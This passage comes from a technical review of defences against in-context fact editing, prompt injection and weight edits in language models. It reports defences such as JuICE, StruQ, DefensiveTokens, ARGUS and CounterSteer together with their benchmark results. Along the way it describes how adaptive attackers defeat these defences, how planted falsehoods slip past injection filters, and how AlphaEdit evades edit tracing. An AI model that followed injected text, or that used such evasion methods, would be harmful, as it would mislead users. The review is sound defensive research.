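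More recent work has looked for directions that apply more broadly. *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (2026) claims to have found one that generalises across knowledge conflicts. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) derives a steering vector from 27 kinds of relation and finds that recall from memory, which defenders need, is harder to induce than copying from the context.

### Running the model twice

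Other methods act on individual attention heads. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) found that the same head can promote either the answer in the prompt or the stored one, depending on the context. A defender therefore cannot rely on switching off a fixed set of "context heads", as earlier researchers' division of influential heads into "context heads" and "memory heads" had implied. In Gemma 2B, switching off one head raised the probability of the contextual answer by 0.13 when the context was a single false sentence, but lowered it by 0.17 when the context was a coherent false paragraph.

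Switching off several heads together also worked less well than their separate effects suggested. With a false paragraph in the prompt, the stored answer had a probability of 0.03. Switching off the best head raised this to 0.12 and switching off the best three raised it to 0.24, but switching off the best ten raised it only to 0.14. Changing an early head alters the input to later heads, which may then behave differently.

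Li and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model that has two layers and one head in each. The first head provides the information needed to copy a word that followed an earlier occurrence of the same phrase. The second head can copy that word or recall a fact about the subject. C₁ and C₂ set how much attention the second head gives to the word and to the subject, while C₃ and C₄ set how strongly it promotes the corresponding answers. The model gives the stored answer if

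exp(C₁) × C₃ < exp(C₂) × C₄

With C₁ = 3, C₂ = 2 and the other two equal to 1, the left side is about 20 and the right side about 7, so the model copies from the prompt. Removing the first head leaves the second with nothing to copy, so it recalls the stored fact instead. But each head looks like a context head when tested alone, and a defender who removes both loses the recall as well.

Their method, JuICE (short for "Just Run Twice"), avoids this by taking its measurements from an undisturbed run. It first uses four examples to choose a few heads, typically five, that can be adjusted without making the desired answer less likely under any type of conflict. For each new prompt, the model runs once while the software saves those heads' outputs. During a second run, the software adds or subtracts scaled copies of the saved outputs at the same places. The second run roughly doubles the computation.

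Li and colleagues tested JuICE on six kinds of fact, such as capitals, book authors and company founders. The table gives average accuracy for two of their models with no false context, with one false sentence, and with a coherent false paragraph. PH3 is the earlier method that switches heads off, and here it used 200 examples to choose them. "Single run" is JuICE without its second run.

| Model | Method | No false context (%) | False sentence (%) | False paragraph (%) |
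|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | None | 78.1 | 11.3 | 0.2 |
| | Instruction to use memory | 78.1 | 29.6 | 10.5 |
| | PH3 | 61.2 | 41.1 | 42.4 |
| | Single run | 76.7 | 59.4 | 52.7 |
| | JuICE | 79.1 | 75.3 | 73.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | None | 82.5 | 25.9 | 0.2 |
| | Instruction to use memory | 82.5 | 55.0 | 19.8 |
| | PH3 | 80.6 | 82.0 | 54.5 |
| | Single run | 80.2 | 74.4 | 71.1 |
| | JuICE | 82.2 | 82.5 | 83.0 |

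With JuICE, Llama 2 was as accurate after a false paragraph as it was with no false context. JuICE selected its attention heads using only examples about capitals, yet they also worked for questions about athletes' sports and company headquarters. A written instruction to rely on memory helped much less, especially against the false paragraph.

These tests come close to the attack that Youssef and colleagues studied. The false-sentence prompt states the wrong capital of a country and then begins the same sentence again, so it is an in-context edit without IKE's 32 demonstrations. However, Li and colleagues scored answers against the correct fact, which isn't always the model's original output. With no false context, JuICE raised Gemma's accuracy on questions about who wrote a book from 73.0% to 79.8%, so it must have changed at least 6.8% of the answers to unedited prompts. Most users would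 welcome those changes, but they would count as errors if the defence were meant to restore the original output.

Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, tested JuICE on a different kind of conflict, between two facts that are both in the model's weights. They trained four models on invented biographies that gave some people two different universities or employers, and separately on real facts paired with false alternatives. They then tried to switch each model from one answer to the other. The table shows the share of answers that switched when they amplified the 30 heads that most supported the wanted answer.

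| Model | Invented biographies (%) | Real facts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 96.0 | 77.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 91.5 | 57.3 |
| OPT 2.7B | 99.4 | 68.4 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 83.9 | 48.3 |

Leaving out heads that supported both answers raised the scores on real facts for every model except GPT2-XL, whose score stayed the same. OPT then had the highest score, at 87.1%. JuICE was still the most effective head-level method on real facts, but scores were lower on real facts than on invented ones, which is a reason for caution about results from tidy test data.

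This study can't show whether JuICE makes a model ignore its prompt, since the false fact wasn't in the prompt. Pham and colleagues also chose the heads by how much each contributed to the desired answer, which a host defending against an unknown edit wouldn't know.

### Switching off heads that copy

A true statement can also push a model towards a wrong answer. Given "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is", a model assigns "Tokyo" a higher probability than it would without the first sentence. Researchers call this effect contextual entrainment. It makes words in the prompt more likely to appear in the output, even when they don't answer the question.

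Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, searched Llama 3.1 8B for heads that cause this effect. They used 19 kinds of relation, including capitals, colours, materials and parts of objects. They gave each head an adjustable switch and trained the switches to favour combinations that restored the right answer while leaving most heads on. Their final intervention switches off 80 of the model's 1,024 heads throughout the prompt.

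The effect size is based on logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. Zheng and Shi define the margin as the right answer's logit ("Beijing") minus the distractor's ("Tokyo"). They kept only cases where the model preferred the right answer when the distractor was absent and where adding the distractor reduced the margin by at least 0.5. This left 1,722 of 2,280 test cases. The average reduction was 3.86, which divides the ratio of the right answer's probability to the distractor's by about 47.

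Switching off the 80 heads recovered 146% of the lost margin on average. Full recovery would be 100%, so the intervention typically overshot, leaving the model favouring the right answer over the distractor by more than it had originally. This is harmless if the aim is a correct answer, but a defence judged by KL divergence from the original probabilities would score worse for it, even when the most probable token was right. Switching off randomly chosen heads had almost no effect or made things slightly worse.

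The side effects were mild. Accuracy on ordinary factual prompts stayed close to the unmodified model's, though it fell further when the heads were chosen for a single kind of relation. The model could also still do simple tasks that it had to learn from examples in the prompt, such as spelling correction and translation. Zheng and Shi repeated their main experiments on Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

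They deliberately used true statements about other subjects, so that nothing in the prompt contradicted the model's stored knowledge about the subject of the question. An in-context edit, however, makes a false statement about that subject. Their intervention might still weaken an edit, because the planted answer also has to reach the output from earlier text. But IKE depends on the model's ability to learn from examples in the prompt, so an intervention that preserves this ability may leave IKE effective.

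### Blocking attention to an irrelevant prefix

Text with no connection to the question can lower accuracy as well. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, measured how different sentences in front of "The capital of Germany is" changed the logit of "Berlin":

| Text before the query | Change in the logit of "Berlin" |
|---|---|
| Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 |
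| The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 |
| Computers are useful. | −1.1 |
| Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | −2.3 |
| The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 |

In this example, the false statement about Munich lowered the logit of "Berlin" only slightly more than the longer sentence about computers did. The table doesn't show the logit of "Munich", which the false statement presumably raised.

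Kukreja and colleagues looked for attention heads that attended to the irrelevant added text while contributing less to the right answer. They chose about ten per model, roughly 1% of all heads, and blocked them from attending to the added text from the last position. The heads keep working, but their attention shifts to the remaining tokens. If a head gave 60% of its attention to the added text, the block scales the remaining 40% up by a factor of 2.5, to 100%. The block therefore removes the distraction and strengthens what the head takes from the question.

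They tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Pythia 6.9B, using two sets of arithmetic word problems, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages and a set of medical questions. Irrelevant material lowered accuracy on all four, and blocking the ten attention heads recovered 48.5% to 63.3% of the loss, with an average of 56.9%. Blocking the top 20 recovered only 30.5%, because the larger set included heads that also use helpful context.

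A more drastic intervention replaced one layer's whole residual stream at the last position with its value from a prompt without the irrelevant text. This recovered 97.6% of the lost accuracy. The intervention would be pointless as a defence against edits, because a host that can run the clean prompt already has the original output.

The ten-head block has the same boundary problem as a reversal token, because someone must tell the software which tokens to block. It has an advantage over deletion when the text mixes useful and useless material, since the other 99% of heads can still use all of it. Kukreja and colleagues didn't test adversarial prompts, and the block may offer little protection against edits because they excluded heads that retrieve answers from helpful context. "The capital of Germany is Munich" has the same form as a helpful statement, so the heads that carry "Munich" to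 the output are probably among those left unblocked.

### Steering that plants facts

Researchers have also used steering to make edits. *SAKE* (Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues, 2025) collects about 100 paraphrases of a query and records the final layer's vector at the last position of each, first without added text and then with text in front that makes the model give the new answer. For Darrieux, the added text would tell the model not to mention French and to repeat a sentence saying that her mother tongue is English. SAKE uses this kind of in-context edit to learn what the vectors should look like, and then no longer needs the added text.

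The method fits a map m(h) = Ah + b that gives the original vectors the same mean and spread as the edited ones. In one dimension, A is the edited standard deviation divided by the original one. If the original vectors have mean 4 and standard deviation 1, and the edited ones have mean 10 and standard deviation 2, the map is m(h) = 2h + 2. A value of 5, one standard deviation above the original mean, becomes 12, one standard deviation above the edited mean. SAKE applies the map only if a new prompt is close enough to the stored paraphrases.

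On CounterFact, SAKE planted the new answer in 97.0% of cases on GPT2-XL and 97.7% on Llama 2 7B. When Scialanga and colleagues added text that raised doubts about the new answer, GPT2-XL edited with SAKE still gave that answer 98.7% of the time. With a bare in-context edit beginning "Imagine that", the figure was 4.0% for GPT2-XL and zero for Llama 2. Later text can evidently overturn a simple in-context edit. But these figures measure only how often the models kept the planted answer, not how often they went back to the original, and a user who can't see the edit would struggle to write a suitable objection to it.

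In *The Anatomy of an Edit*, Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026) built MEGA, a successor to SAKE. They first calculated how much each layer of GPT2-XL and Llama 2 7B contributed to the old and new answers after four kinds of edit, including IKE. In all four, attention in the middle and later layers did most to promote the new answer, while attention and the feed-forward networks together suppressed the old one. MEGA applies SAKE's kind of map to those attention layers instead of the final layer alone. On 120 CounterFact edits, it succeeded 99% of the time on both models, and its edits carried over to paraphrases more often than SAKE's did (93% against 85% on GPT2-XL).

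Their analysis suggests where a defence against IKE might intervene, and that weakening the planted answer wouldn't be enough, because the edit also suppresses the original answer. If a host only reduced the probability of "English", the model might answer "German". The analysis is observational, though. It attributes the output to layers but doesn't prove that changing those layers would undo an edit.

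In principle, a defender could reverse SAKE's map. In the one-dimensional example, the inverse is m(h) = h/2 − 1, which turns 12 back into 5. Neither Scialanga and colleagues nor Cao and colleagues tested an inverse map as a defence. They did not need one to remove their own edits, because the software could stop applying the edit's map.

SAKE learns a separate map for each fact, from prompts that contain the new answer. Unlike an editor, a host defending its model doesn't know in advance which fact will be changed, and if it did, it could look up its own original output. A useful inverse would therefore have to work for facts that weren't in its training data. The direction that Minder and colleagues found is more promising here because it concerns the choice between prompt and memory rather than any particular answer.

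### The missing test against IKE

None of these studies applies steering to malicious IKE prompts and compares the result with the original output, and a brief literature search found no other study that does. Steering against injected instructions is a separate line of work. The evidence for steering as a defence against in-context edits therefore comes from related problems, and the most relevant results are those on false sentences and paragraphs.

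The missing experiment would probably take little work. Minder and colleagues already have a direction for Llama 3.1 8B, one of the three models in the founding study. A researcher could give the model the same IKE prompts from CounterFact, set the value along that direction to −6 at layer 16, and count how often the next token matches the one produced by the clean prompt. A single continuous reversal token achieved 82.4% on that measure. Running the clean prompts at the same setting would show how many ordinary answers the steering changes. If the setting failed, the researcher could try other values or layers, since 32 demonstrations may push the model towards the prompt much harder than one false paragraph does.

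A fair test would also include an attacker who knows about the steering. An attacker who controls the wrapper can't switch the steering off but can choose the text the model receives. Some attention heads had opposite effects depending on whether a falsehood was written as a sentence or a paragraph, so its form matters, and an attacker could try many forms.

### What happens to useful context

Steering a model away from its prompt also makes it ignore text that it should use, as does a reversal token that works as intended. The direction in layer 16 distinguishes answers drawn from the prompt from those drawn from memory, regardless of whether the prompt is true, so the −6 setting would suppress accurate context as well as planted falsehoods.

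Kukreja and colleagues measured a loss of this kind when they restored the outputs of all attention heads in the middle layers to what they would have been without the added text. When the text was irrelevant, this recovered 41% to 90% of the drop in the right answer's logit. When the text contained the right answer, it removed 45% to 87% of the benefit. Their ten-head block avoided most of this damage, but probably only because it does not change the heads that an edit would use.

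Steering a model towards its stored knowledge conflicts with what many developers want. They retrieve documents because that knowledge may be out of date, and then find that the model sometimes ignores the documents. *CoRect* (2026) changes internal vectors to make models follow retrieved evidence when it contradicts what they have stored. JuICE can favour either stored knowledge or the prompt, but a host can't apply both settings to the same answer. With its signs set to favour the prompt, JuICE raised Gemma 2B's average accuracy on five context-based tests from 45.0% to 66.2%.

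A single conversation can require a model to use both the context and its stored knowledge. Minder and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a summary of an opinion article and then for criticisms of its argument. The summary should come from the article, while the criticisms need knowledge from outside it. They leave it to future work to build a model that adjusts how much it relies on the context from one question to the next.

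A host could limit the damage by steering only when a detector reports an edit. But if edits are rare, most of the top-ten detector's alarms will be false, so the host would mostly steer answers to unedited prompts.

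## Defences built against injected instructions

Researchers have studied prompt injection far more than in-context edits. Some defences against injection use the same tools as defences against in-context edits, namely trained tokens and activation steering. Several have also been tested against attackers who knew how the defence worked, which Youssef and colleagues did not do for their reversal token.

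These defences were built for a different setting. A developer writes instructions for the model, and the application adds outside data, such as an email or a web page. The developer and the user are honest, and the attacker controls only the data. An attack succeeds if the model carries out an instruction hidden in that data.

### Separate channels for instructions and data

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) traces prompt injection to the old design fault of sending commands and data through the same channel. Early payphones had this fault. A caller could play a 2,600-hertz tone into the handset, and the exchange would treat it as a signal from the phone itself and connect the call for free. A language model likewise receives one string of text, with no reliable boundary between the developer's instruction and the data it applies to, such as an email.

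StruQ uses reserved tokens to mark where the instruction, the data and the response begin. A filter deletes these markers from the incoming data, so an attacker can't use them to fake the start of a new instruction. The filter repeats until the text stops changing, because one deletion can create another marker. If the marker were STOP, deleting it once from STSTOPOP would leave STOP.

The model also has to learn what the markers mean. Chen, Piet and colleagues fine-tuned two models on ordinary pairs of instructions and answers, leaving half of the examples unchanged. In the other half, if an example included data, they added a second instruction to that data, sometimes after a fake response to the first instruction. The target answer always addressed only the genuine instruction.

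The tests used Llama 7B and Mistral 7B on 208 examples, most with an injected instruction to print a particular word. The best hand-written attack succeeded 96% of the time without the defence, but none succeeded more than 2% of the time with it. The strongest optimised attack still succeeded 58% of the time on Llama, down from 97%, and 56% on Mistral, down from 99%. The quality of ordinary answers barely changed. GPT-4 preferred Llama's answers to those of a reference model 67.6% of the time, compared with 67.2% without the defence, while Mistral's score fell from 80.0% to 78.7%.

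### Five vectors in front of the prompt

StruQ changes the model's weights, so every developer who uses the model gets the defended version. DefensiveTokens, from a team with the same lead author, leave the weights alone. Chen, Wang and colleagues trained five new embeddings on examples built in the same way as StruQ's. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, that means adjusting about 20,000 numbers. With t for the five embeddings, x for the input and y for the target answer, the loss is

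L = −log p(y | [t; x])

The loss falls as the model gives the target answer a higher probability. The targets are the undefended model's own answers to the examples without injections, which helps preserve its usual style. A reversal token's target is also the model's own output for a clean prompt. Training took one hour on four Nvidia A100 processors.

The embeddings go before the whole input, including the beginning-of-sequence token. On Llama 3.1 8B, a single embedding at the end of the input stopped every simple attack, but the model's answers beat those of a reference model only 10.7% of the time, compared with 28.4% when the embedding came first. Chen, Wang and colleagues think the starting position gives the embeddings more control over the output. In these models, every later token can attend to embeddings placed there.

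The table shows results with five embeddings on instructions from the AlpacaFarm test set. Answer quality is the share of answers to clean inputs that GPT-4o preferred over a reference model's.

| Model | Simple attack, before and after (%) | Optimised attack, before and after (%) | Answer quality, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51.4, 0.5 | 94.7, 37.5 | 26.5, 27.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.2, 0.5 | 96.2, 24.6 | 29.1, 28.5 |
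| Falcon 3 7B | 84.6, 4.8 | 94.2, 59.4 | 30.7, 29.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93.3, 1.0 | 95.7, 73.6 | 32.7, 34.2 |

Attackers who knew the exact embeddings and optimised their text against them still succeeded almost three quarters of the time on Qwen. Training all the model's weights with StruQ's method gave better protection. The optimised attack then succeeded 28.8% of the time on average, compared with 48.8% against DefensiveTokens.

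The defence reduced ordinary performance only slightly. Average answer quality on AlpacaFarm was essentially unchanged, and on a second test set it fell from 52.3% to 51.1%, with the largest drop, 3.6 points, on Qwen. Developers who don't need the protection can leave out the embeddings and use the original model unchanged.

### What the size of the embeddings shows

Chen, Wang and colleagues measured the size of each embedding by adding up the absolute values of its numbers. On Llama 3.1 8B, the defensive embeddings averaged 4,332, while the vocabulary tokens averaged 34 and none exceeded 47. They conclude that it is almost impossible to find vocabulary tokens that defend the model as well as the defensive embeddings do. If the same were true of reversal tokens, it could explain why the search for one in the ordinary vocabulary failed on Llama 3.1.

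However, most of this size was probably there before training began. The embeddings start as random numbers with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Their absolute values average about 0.8, so 4,096 of them add up to roughly 3,270. The gap between 34 and 4,332 therefore reflects the starting values more than what a defence needs.

Embeddings that started at an ordinary size could also work. When Chen, Wang and colleagues started from the embedding of a blank space, one trained embedding reduced the success rate of simple attacks to 7.7%. Using 20 reduced it to zero, though answer quality fell to 25.9%. They suspect that training has to enlarge such embeddings before it can find a good solution, but they don't report the final sizes.

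A direct search for protective wording gives better evidence that ordinary tokens are a poor substitute. TextGrad, an automated method, rewrote the instructions using feedback from GPT-4o. On Llama 3 8B, the rewritten instructions stopped all the simple attacks but reduced answer quality on the second test set from 50.0% to 1.1%. On Qwen, they gave no protection. However, the search covered only a tiny part of the possible wordings, and a token that makes a model ignore instructions need not resemble one that cancels a false fact. The beginning-of-sequence token, which is already in the vocabulary, reversed many edits on GPT2-XL and GPT-J.

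### Steering after an alarm

*ARGUS* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is a steering defence for models that process images, video and sound. An attacker might, for example, add written instructions to a picture or synthetic speech to a recording. ARGUS uses a probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal vectors, to check whether the input contains an injected instruction. It steers the model only if the probe detects one.

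To find a steering direction, Lu and colleagues completed each input containing an injected instruction twice, once with the correct answer to the user's question and once with the answer the attacker wanted. Probes distinguished the two with nearly 100% accuracy in most layers, and several orthogonal directions separated them well. ARGUS learns a mixture of these directions that makes the correct answer as likely as possible under attack.

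The steering is only as strong as it needs to be. A second set of probes gives each internal vector a a score, w·a + b, which is positive if the model seems to be following the attacker. ARGUS subtracts αw from the vector, where

α = max(0, (w·a + b + τ) / ‖w‖²)

This moves the score to −τ, a typical value for a model that is following the user. Suppose w = (1, 2), b = 0, τ = 2 and the current vector is (1, 1). The score is 3 and ‖w‖² is 5, so α is (3 + 2)/5 = 1. The new vector is (0, −1), with a score of −2. If the score is already at or below −τ, α is zero and the vector doesn't change. The first token of the answer instead gets a fixed amount of steering.

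After the steering, a final probe checks whether the model still seems to be following the attacker's instructions. If so, the software replaces the answer with a refusal. Lu and colleagues tested the whole system on their own benchmark, using Qwen2-VL 7B for images and video and Kimi-Audio 7B for sound.

| Input | Attack success, before and after (%) | User's task correct under attack, before and after (%) | User's task correct without attack, before and after (%) |
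|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 25.1, 0.1 | 30.9, 46.3 | 49.6, 49.6 |
| Video | 28.2, 0.1 | 25.4, 37.8 | 37.6, 37.6 |
| Sound | 12.6, 0.0 | 45.6, 58.0 | 65.7, 65.7 |

Without the final check, 4.3% of the attacks on images still succeeded. Performance on clean inputs didn't change because the first probe made almost no errors.

That probe's test was easy because every injected instruction told the model to ignore its other instructions and print random strings. The training examples were different, so the probe did generalise, but attackers can phrase instructions in many other ways. Lu and colleagues assumed an attacker with no access to the model's internals and didn't test one who knew about the defence. An attacker who gets past the first probe also avoids the steering and the final check, because both run only when that probe flags an injection.

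### Steering everything the model retrieves

*CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) describes a defence that works without a detector. It is for agents, which are models that use software tools to do things such as read email or make payments. The defence applies the same steering to every token that a tool returns, whether or not the text contains an attack. The host must track which tokens came from a tool, but it doesn't have to check them for attacks.

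Russinovich starts from pairs of cases in which the model either followed or resisted an injected instruction. The difference between the average internal vectors of the two groups gives a direction d. While the model processes the prompt, CounterSteer replaces the vector h of each retrieved token, in a few chosen layers, with

h_new = ‖h‖ × (h − ασd) / ‖h − ασd‖

Here σ measures how much the vectors normally vary along d, and α sets the strength of the subtraction. The formula subtracts ασ along d and then restores the vector's original length. If h = (3, 4), d = (1, 0) and ασ = 3, the subtraction gives (0, 4), and restoring the original length of 5 gives (0, 5). CounterSteer doesn't edit the user's message or the model's own answer.

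Russinovich accepts a direction only if steering along it changes the model's behaviour. One candidate separated successful attacks from failed ones very well, but attacks succeeded 29.9% of the time with steering along it and 30.3% without. An accurate probe can therefore be useless for steering, because it may detect a consequence of the model's choice rather than its cause.

The main test used 180 cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark of multi-step tasks in which tool results contain injected instructions. Benign performance is the defended model's success rate on tasks without an attack, as a percentage of the undefended model's rate.

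| Model | Attack success, before and after (%) | Benign performance retained (%) |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 47.5, 7.9 | 94.4 |
| Qwen3 30B | 48.9, 7.2 | 94.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 23.9, 0.6 | 92.9 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 22.2, 5.6 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0, 5.0 | 100 |

The 94.4% figure for gpt-oss-20b ignores differences in the spaces and dashes the model wrote. A strict comparison gives 85.2%. Detectors could block more attacks, with a much larger loss of benign performance. One detector, PIGuard, reduced attack success on gpt-oss-20b to 1.1%, but the model kept only 58% of its benign performance.

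Steering also affects how well the model uses the text it retrieves. When Russinovich put standard test questions inside steered text, gpt-oss-20b solved arithmetic problems as well as before but lost 10.8 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 15.2 points on a test of following detailed instructions. Some loss on the instruction-following test is unsurprising, because the defence is meant to stop the model from following instructions in steered text. The multiple-choice result is more worrying for an agent that must reason about the documents it finds.

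CounterSteer resisted informed attackers fairly well. An automated attacker that kept adapting to the live defence succeeded in 17.5% of cases on gpt-oss-20b, down from 67.3% without the defence, and in 18.8% on Qwen3 30B, down from 73.0%. Russinovich found the undefended rate on Llama 3.1 8B too low to compare defences. Attackers who had the exact steering vector for gpt-oss-20b succeeded in 2 of 52 cases. Russinovich ran no adaptive tests on Gemma 4 or GLM-4.5-Air. He didn't test DefensiveTokens, and his attempt to adapt ARGUS to text produced no valid measurement, so the three defences have not been compared directly.

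More persistent attackers may do better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attacker that adapted over hundreds of rounds to extract secrets from nine defended systems. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that worked used ordinary software to check each response for the secrets before the user saw it, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. This check works because the developer knows which secrets to look for, but nobody has a similar list of the falsehoods an attacker might plant.

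### From instructions to planted facts

Suppose a user asks for Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue, and the application retrieves a page that falsely says it was English. A model trained with StruQ treats the page as data and ignores any instructions in it. It still uses the page to answer the question, so the user gets the planted answer, "English", even though the defence has worked as intended.

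The training may even encourage models to accept false statements in the data. The target answers in StruQ and DefensiveTokens use the data as given, whether the task is to summarise an email or answer a question about a passage, and the loss does not penalise a model for accepting a false statement.

A malicious wrapper can avoid these defences by putting its edit prompt in the instructions, which StruQ and DefensiveTokens treat as trusted and CounterSteer doesn't steer. The defences are relevant only if an outsider has planted the falsehood in the data.

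Russinovich's results for what he calls parameter manipulation suggest how well such a falsehood would work. In this attack, the agent takes the action the user wanted but with a detail chosen by the attacker, such as a different account number. When attackers could try 24 wordings per case on gpt-oss-20b, they succeeded in 13 of 18 cases with CounterSteer and in all 18 without it. The wordings that worked best looked like bland corrections. Steering helped less against injections that sounded less like commands. It reduced the success of injections that claimed authority by 65% to 79%, but reduced the success of plain ones by only 34%.

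Probes gave a possible explanation for why CounterSteer didn't help. From the injected text, they predicted whether the attack would succeed only about as well as chance. They became accurate only when the model was writing the false detail into its action. By then, the model had typically quoted the injected sentence in its reasoning and adopted it. CounterSteer acts on the retrieved text, where the probes couldn't predict the outcome. Steering the model while it wrote didn't help either.

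Parameter manipulation can still involve an instruction, but AgentDojo's banking tasks come closer to a planted fact. A user asks the agent to pay a bill to which the attacker has added a false item. Russinovich describes the text that succeeded as "data, not an instruction". On these tasks, the adaptive attacker succeeded 46% of the time against CounterSteer. It succeeded 47% of the time against SecAlign, a later training method from the group behind StruQ, although SecAlign had stopped almost all parameter manipulation.

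In *PIArena*, Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested eight defences directly against planted facts, using knowledge corruption, the same kind of attack with false passages that Wang and colleagues used to test AttnTrace. The questions came from Natural Questions, and the default model was Qwen3 4B. The defences included SecAlign++, a descendant of StruQ, but not StruQ itself, DefensiveTokens, ARGUS or CounterSteer. *LongPIBench* (2026) reports that many researchers consider Meta SecAlign 8B, a model from the same line of work as SecAlign++, the state of the art. The table compares the planted facts with injected instructions on the same dataset.

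| Defence | Type | Injected instruction succeeded (%) | Planted fact succeeded (%) | Clean questions answered correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 68 | 81 | 91 |
| PISanitizer | Cleans the text | 5 | 67 | 91 |
| DataFilter | Cleans the text | 33 | 78 | 83 |
| PromptArmor | Cleans the text | 62 | 82 | 91 |
| SecAlign++ | Trained model | 5 | 58 | 78 |
| DataSentinel | Detector | 23 | 44 | 80 |
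| PromptGuard | Detector | 21 | 74 | 83 |
| PIGuard | Detector | 23 | 81 | 91 |
| Attention Tracker | Detector | 0 | 1 | 0 |

PISanitizer and SecAlign++ stopped nearly all the injected instructions but let through most of the planted facts. SecAlign++ did somewhat better, though part of its advantage may come from using a model with different training. Even with SecAlign++, the model answered only 50% of the questions correctly under attack, compared with 43% without a defence. Attention Tracker's near-perfect score doesn't show that it is a useful defence, because it also blocked the clean questions.

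DataSentinel's 44% is harder to explain. It inserts its own instruction and raises an alarm if the input overrides it, so *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) argues that it should not react to text that contains only a false claim. False alarms may explain some of the difference, since DataSentinel also lowered the model's score on clean questions by 11 points, but they can't easily explain all of it. The same paper warns against assuming that false claims always work, citing a study by Thornton in which comments stating that code had already passed an audit did not significantly change the verdicts of eight code-review models.

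Geng and colleagues conclude that neither the models nor the defences can check whether the information is correct, and they recommend work on verifying content. Their results cover retrieved passages rather than IKE's demonstrations, but neither contains a command for the model to ignore, so there is little reason to expect these defences to do better against IKE.

The training method behind DefensiveTokens may carry over to in-context edits better than the finished tokens do. A host could train embeddings for the front of the prompt on in-context edits, with the original output as the target. Unlike with a reversal token, the host could then add them itself without knowing where the edit ends and the query begins. Chen, Wang and colleagues didn't try this. The training examples would also have to include true statements that the model should use, or the embeddings would teach it to disregard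 its context. Even then, the model, like the host, would have to tell a planted lie from an honest correction.

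## Undoing edits written into the weights

A weight edit stores the false fact in the model's parameters, so even a clean prompt produces the false answer, and there is no added text to delete or ignore. A defender who can get a trusted copy of the original model is better off using that. The problem is harder when a stranger has altered and uploaded a model whose original was never published. It is also harder when the uploader has fine-tuned a public model, because nearly every weight then differs from the published version and a comparison no longer points to the edit. In both cases, the defender has only the altered weights to work from.

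### How ROME stores a new fact

ROME changes one matrix, W, in the feed-forward network of a middle layer. It treats this matrix as a lookup table. One vector, the key, represents the subject, and multiplying it by W gives a second vector, the value, which carries information about that subject. To edit Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue, ROME takes the key at the last token of her name and searches for a value that makes "English" the likely answer. It then changes the matrix so that her key produces the new value:

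W′ = W + uvᵀ

Here u is a column of numbers and vᵀ is a row. Their product is a full-sized matrix in which every row is a multiple of vᵀ, which makes it a rank-one matrix.

### Reading the planted answer from the matrix

*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, by the four researchers behind the founding study, introduces EditScope, a method that infers the planted object from the edited matrix. EditScope gives the model the same five random embeddings each time and changes only the edited matrix it inserts. During training, it inserts one edited matrix after another and adjusts other weights in the model until the model outputs the object that each edit planted. For the Darrieux edit, the correct output is "English", even though the prompt contains neither her name nor a question.

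The researchers trained EditScope on 600 ROME edits covering 20 kinds of relation. The table gives its accuracy on new edits when it adjusted only the layer containing the edited matrix.

| Model | Relations used in training (%) | Other relations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 99.4 | 99.7 |
| GPT-J | 97.6 | 94.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.5 | 91.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 91.2 | 87.5 |

They attribute these scores mainly to overfitting, in which ROME makes the planted object far more probable than necessary. AlphaEdit, a later method that confines its changes to directions with little effect on other stored knowledge, avoids much of this overfitting. EditScope identified only 1.9% of AlphaEdit's planted objects on GPT2-XL and 2.8% on Llama 3, so an attacker could escape tracing by using AlphaEdit instead.

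The training also needs hundreds of matrices with one known edit each, and making them requires a clean copy of the model. A defender with a clean copy doesn't need EditScope to repair the model, though EditScope could still help an investigator learn what the attacker wanted. A defender without a clean copy might add practice edits to the altered model, but the paper reports no test of this.

The object is also only part of the edited fact. A separate classifier guessed the relation from the edited matrix. With 30 relations to choose from, it was right 65% of the time on GPT2-XL, 57% on GPT-J and 27% on Llama 3, compared with about 4% for a random baseline. Neither method recovers the subject, so an investigator might learn that an edit had changed someone's mother tongue to English but not who that person was.

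### Removing the largest components

The repair method in the same paper doesn't need to know the fact. It uses singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix into a sum of rank-one matrices:

W′ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

All the vectors have length 1, so the singular values σ, in descending order, give the size of each component. An edit has to override what the model already stores about the subject, so the researchers expected it to appear among the largest components.

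A 3 × 3 matrix with 3, 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere shows why deleting those components can work, and when it fails. If an edit adds 9 to the last diagonal entry, the singular values become 10, 3 and 2. Deleting the largest component removes the edit, along with the original 1. If the edit adds only 1.5, the singular values become 3, 2.5 and 2, and the edit is in the second component. Deleting the largest component then damages the original matrix and leaves the edit in place.

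GPT2-XL resembles the first case, since its largest component after a ROME edit pointed in almost the same direction as the added matrix, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. On GPT-J the similarity was 0.77, and the second component also resembled the edit. On Llama 3, no component averaged above 0.37, and the edit was spread over several of them.

The researchers tested the repair on 310 ROME edits, one at a time. The table shows the average KL divergence between the original and repaired models' outputs for the edited facts, by the number of components removed.

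| Model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 6.04 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
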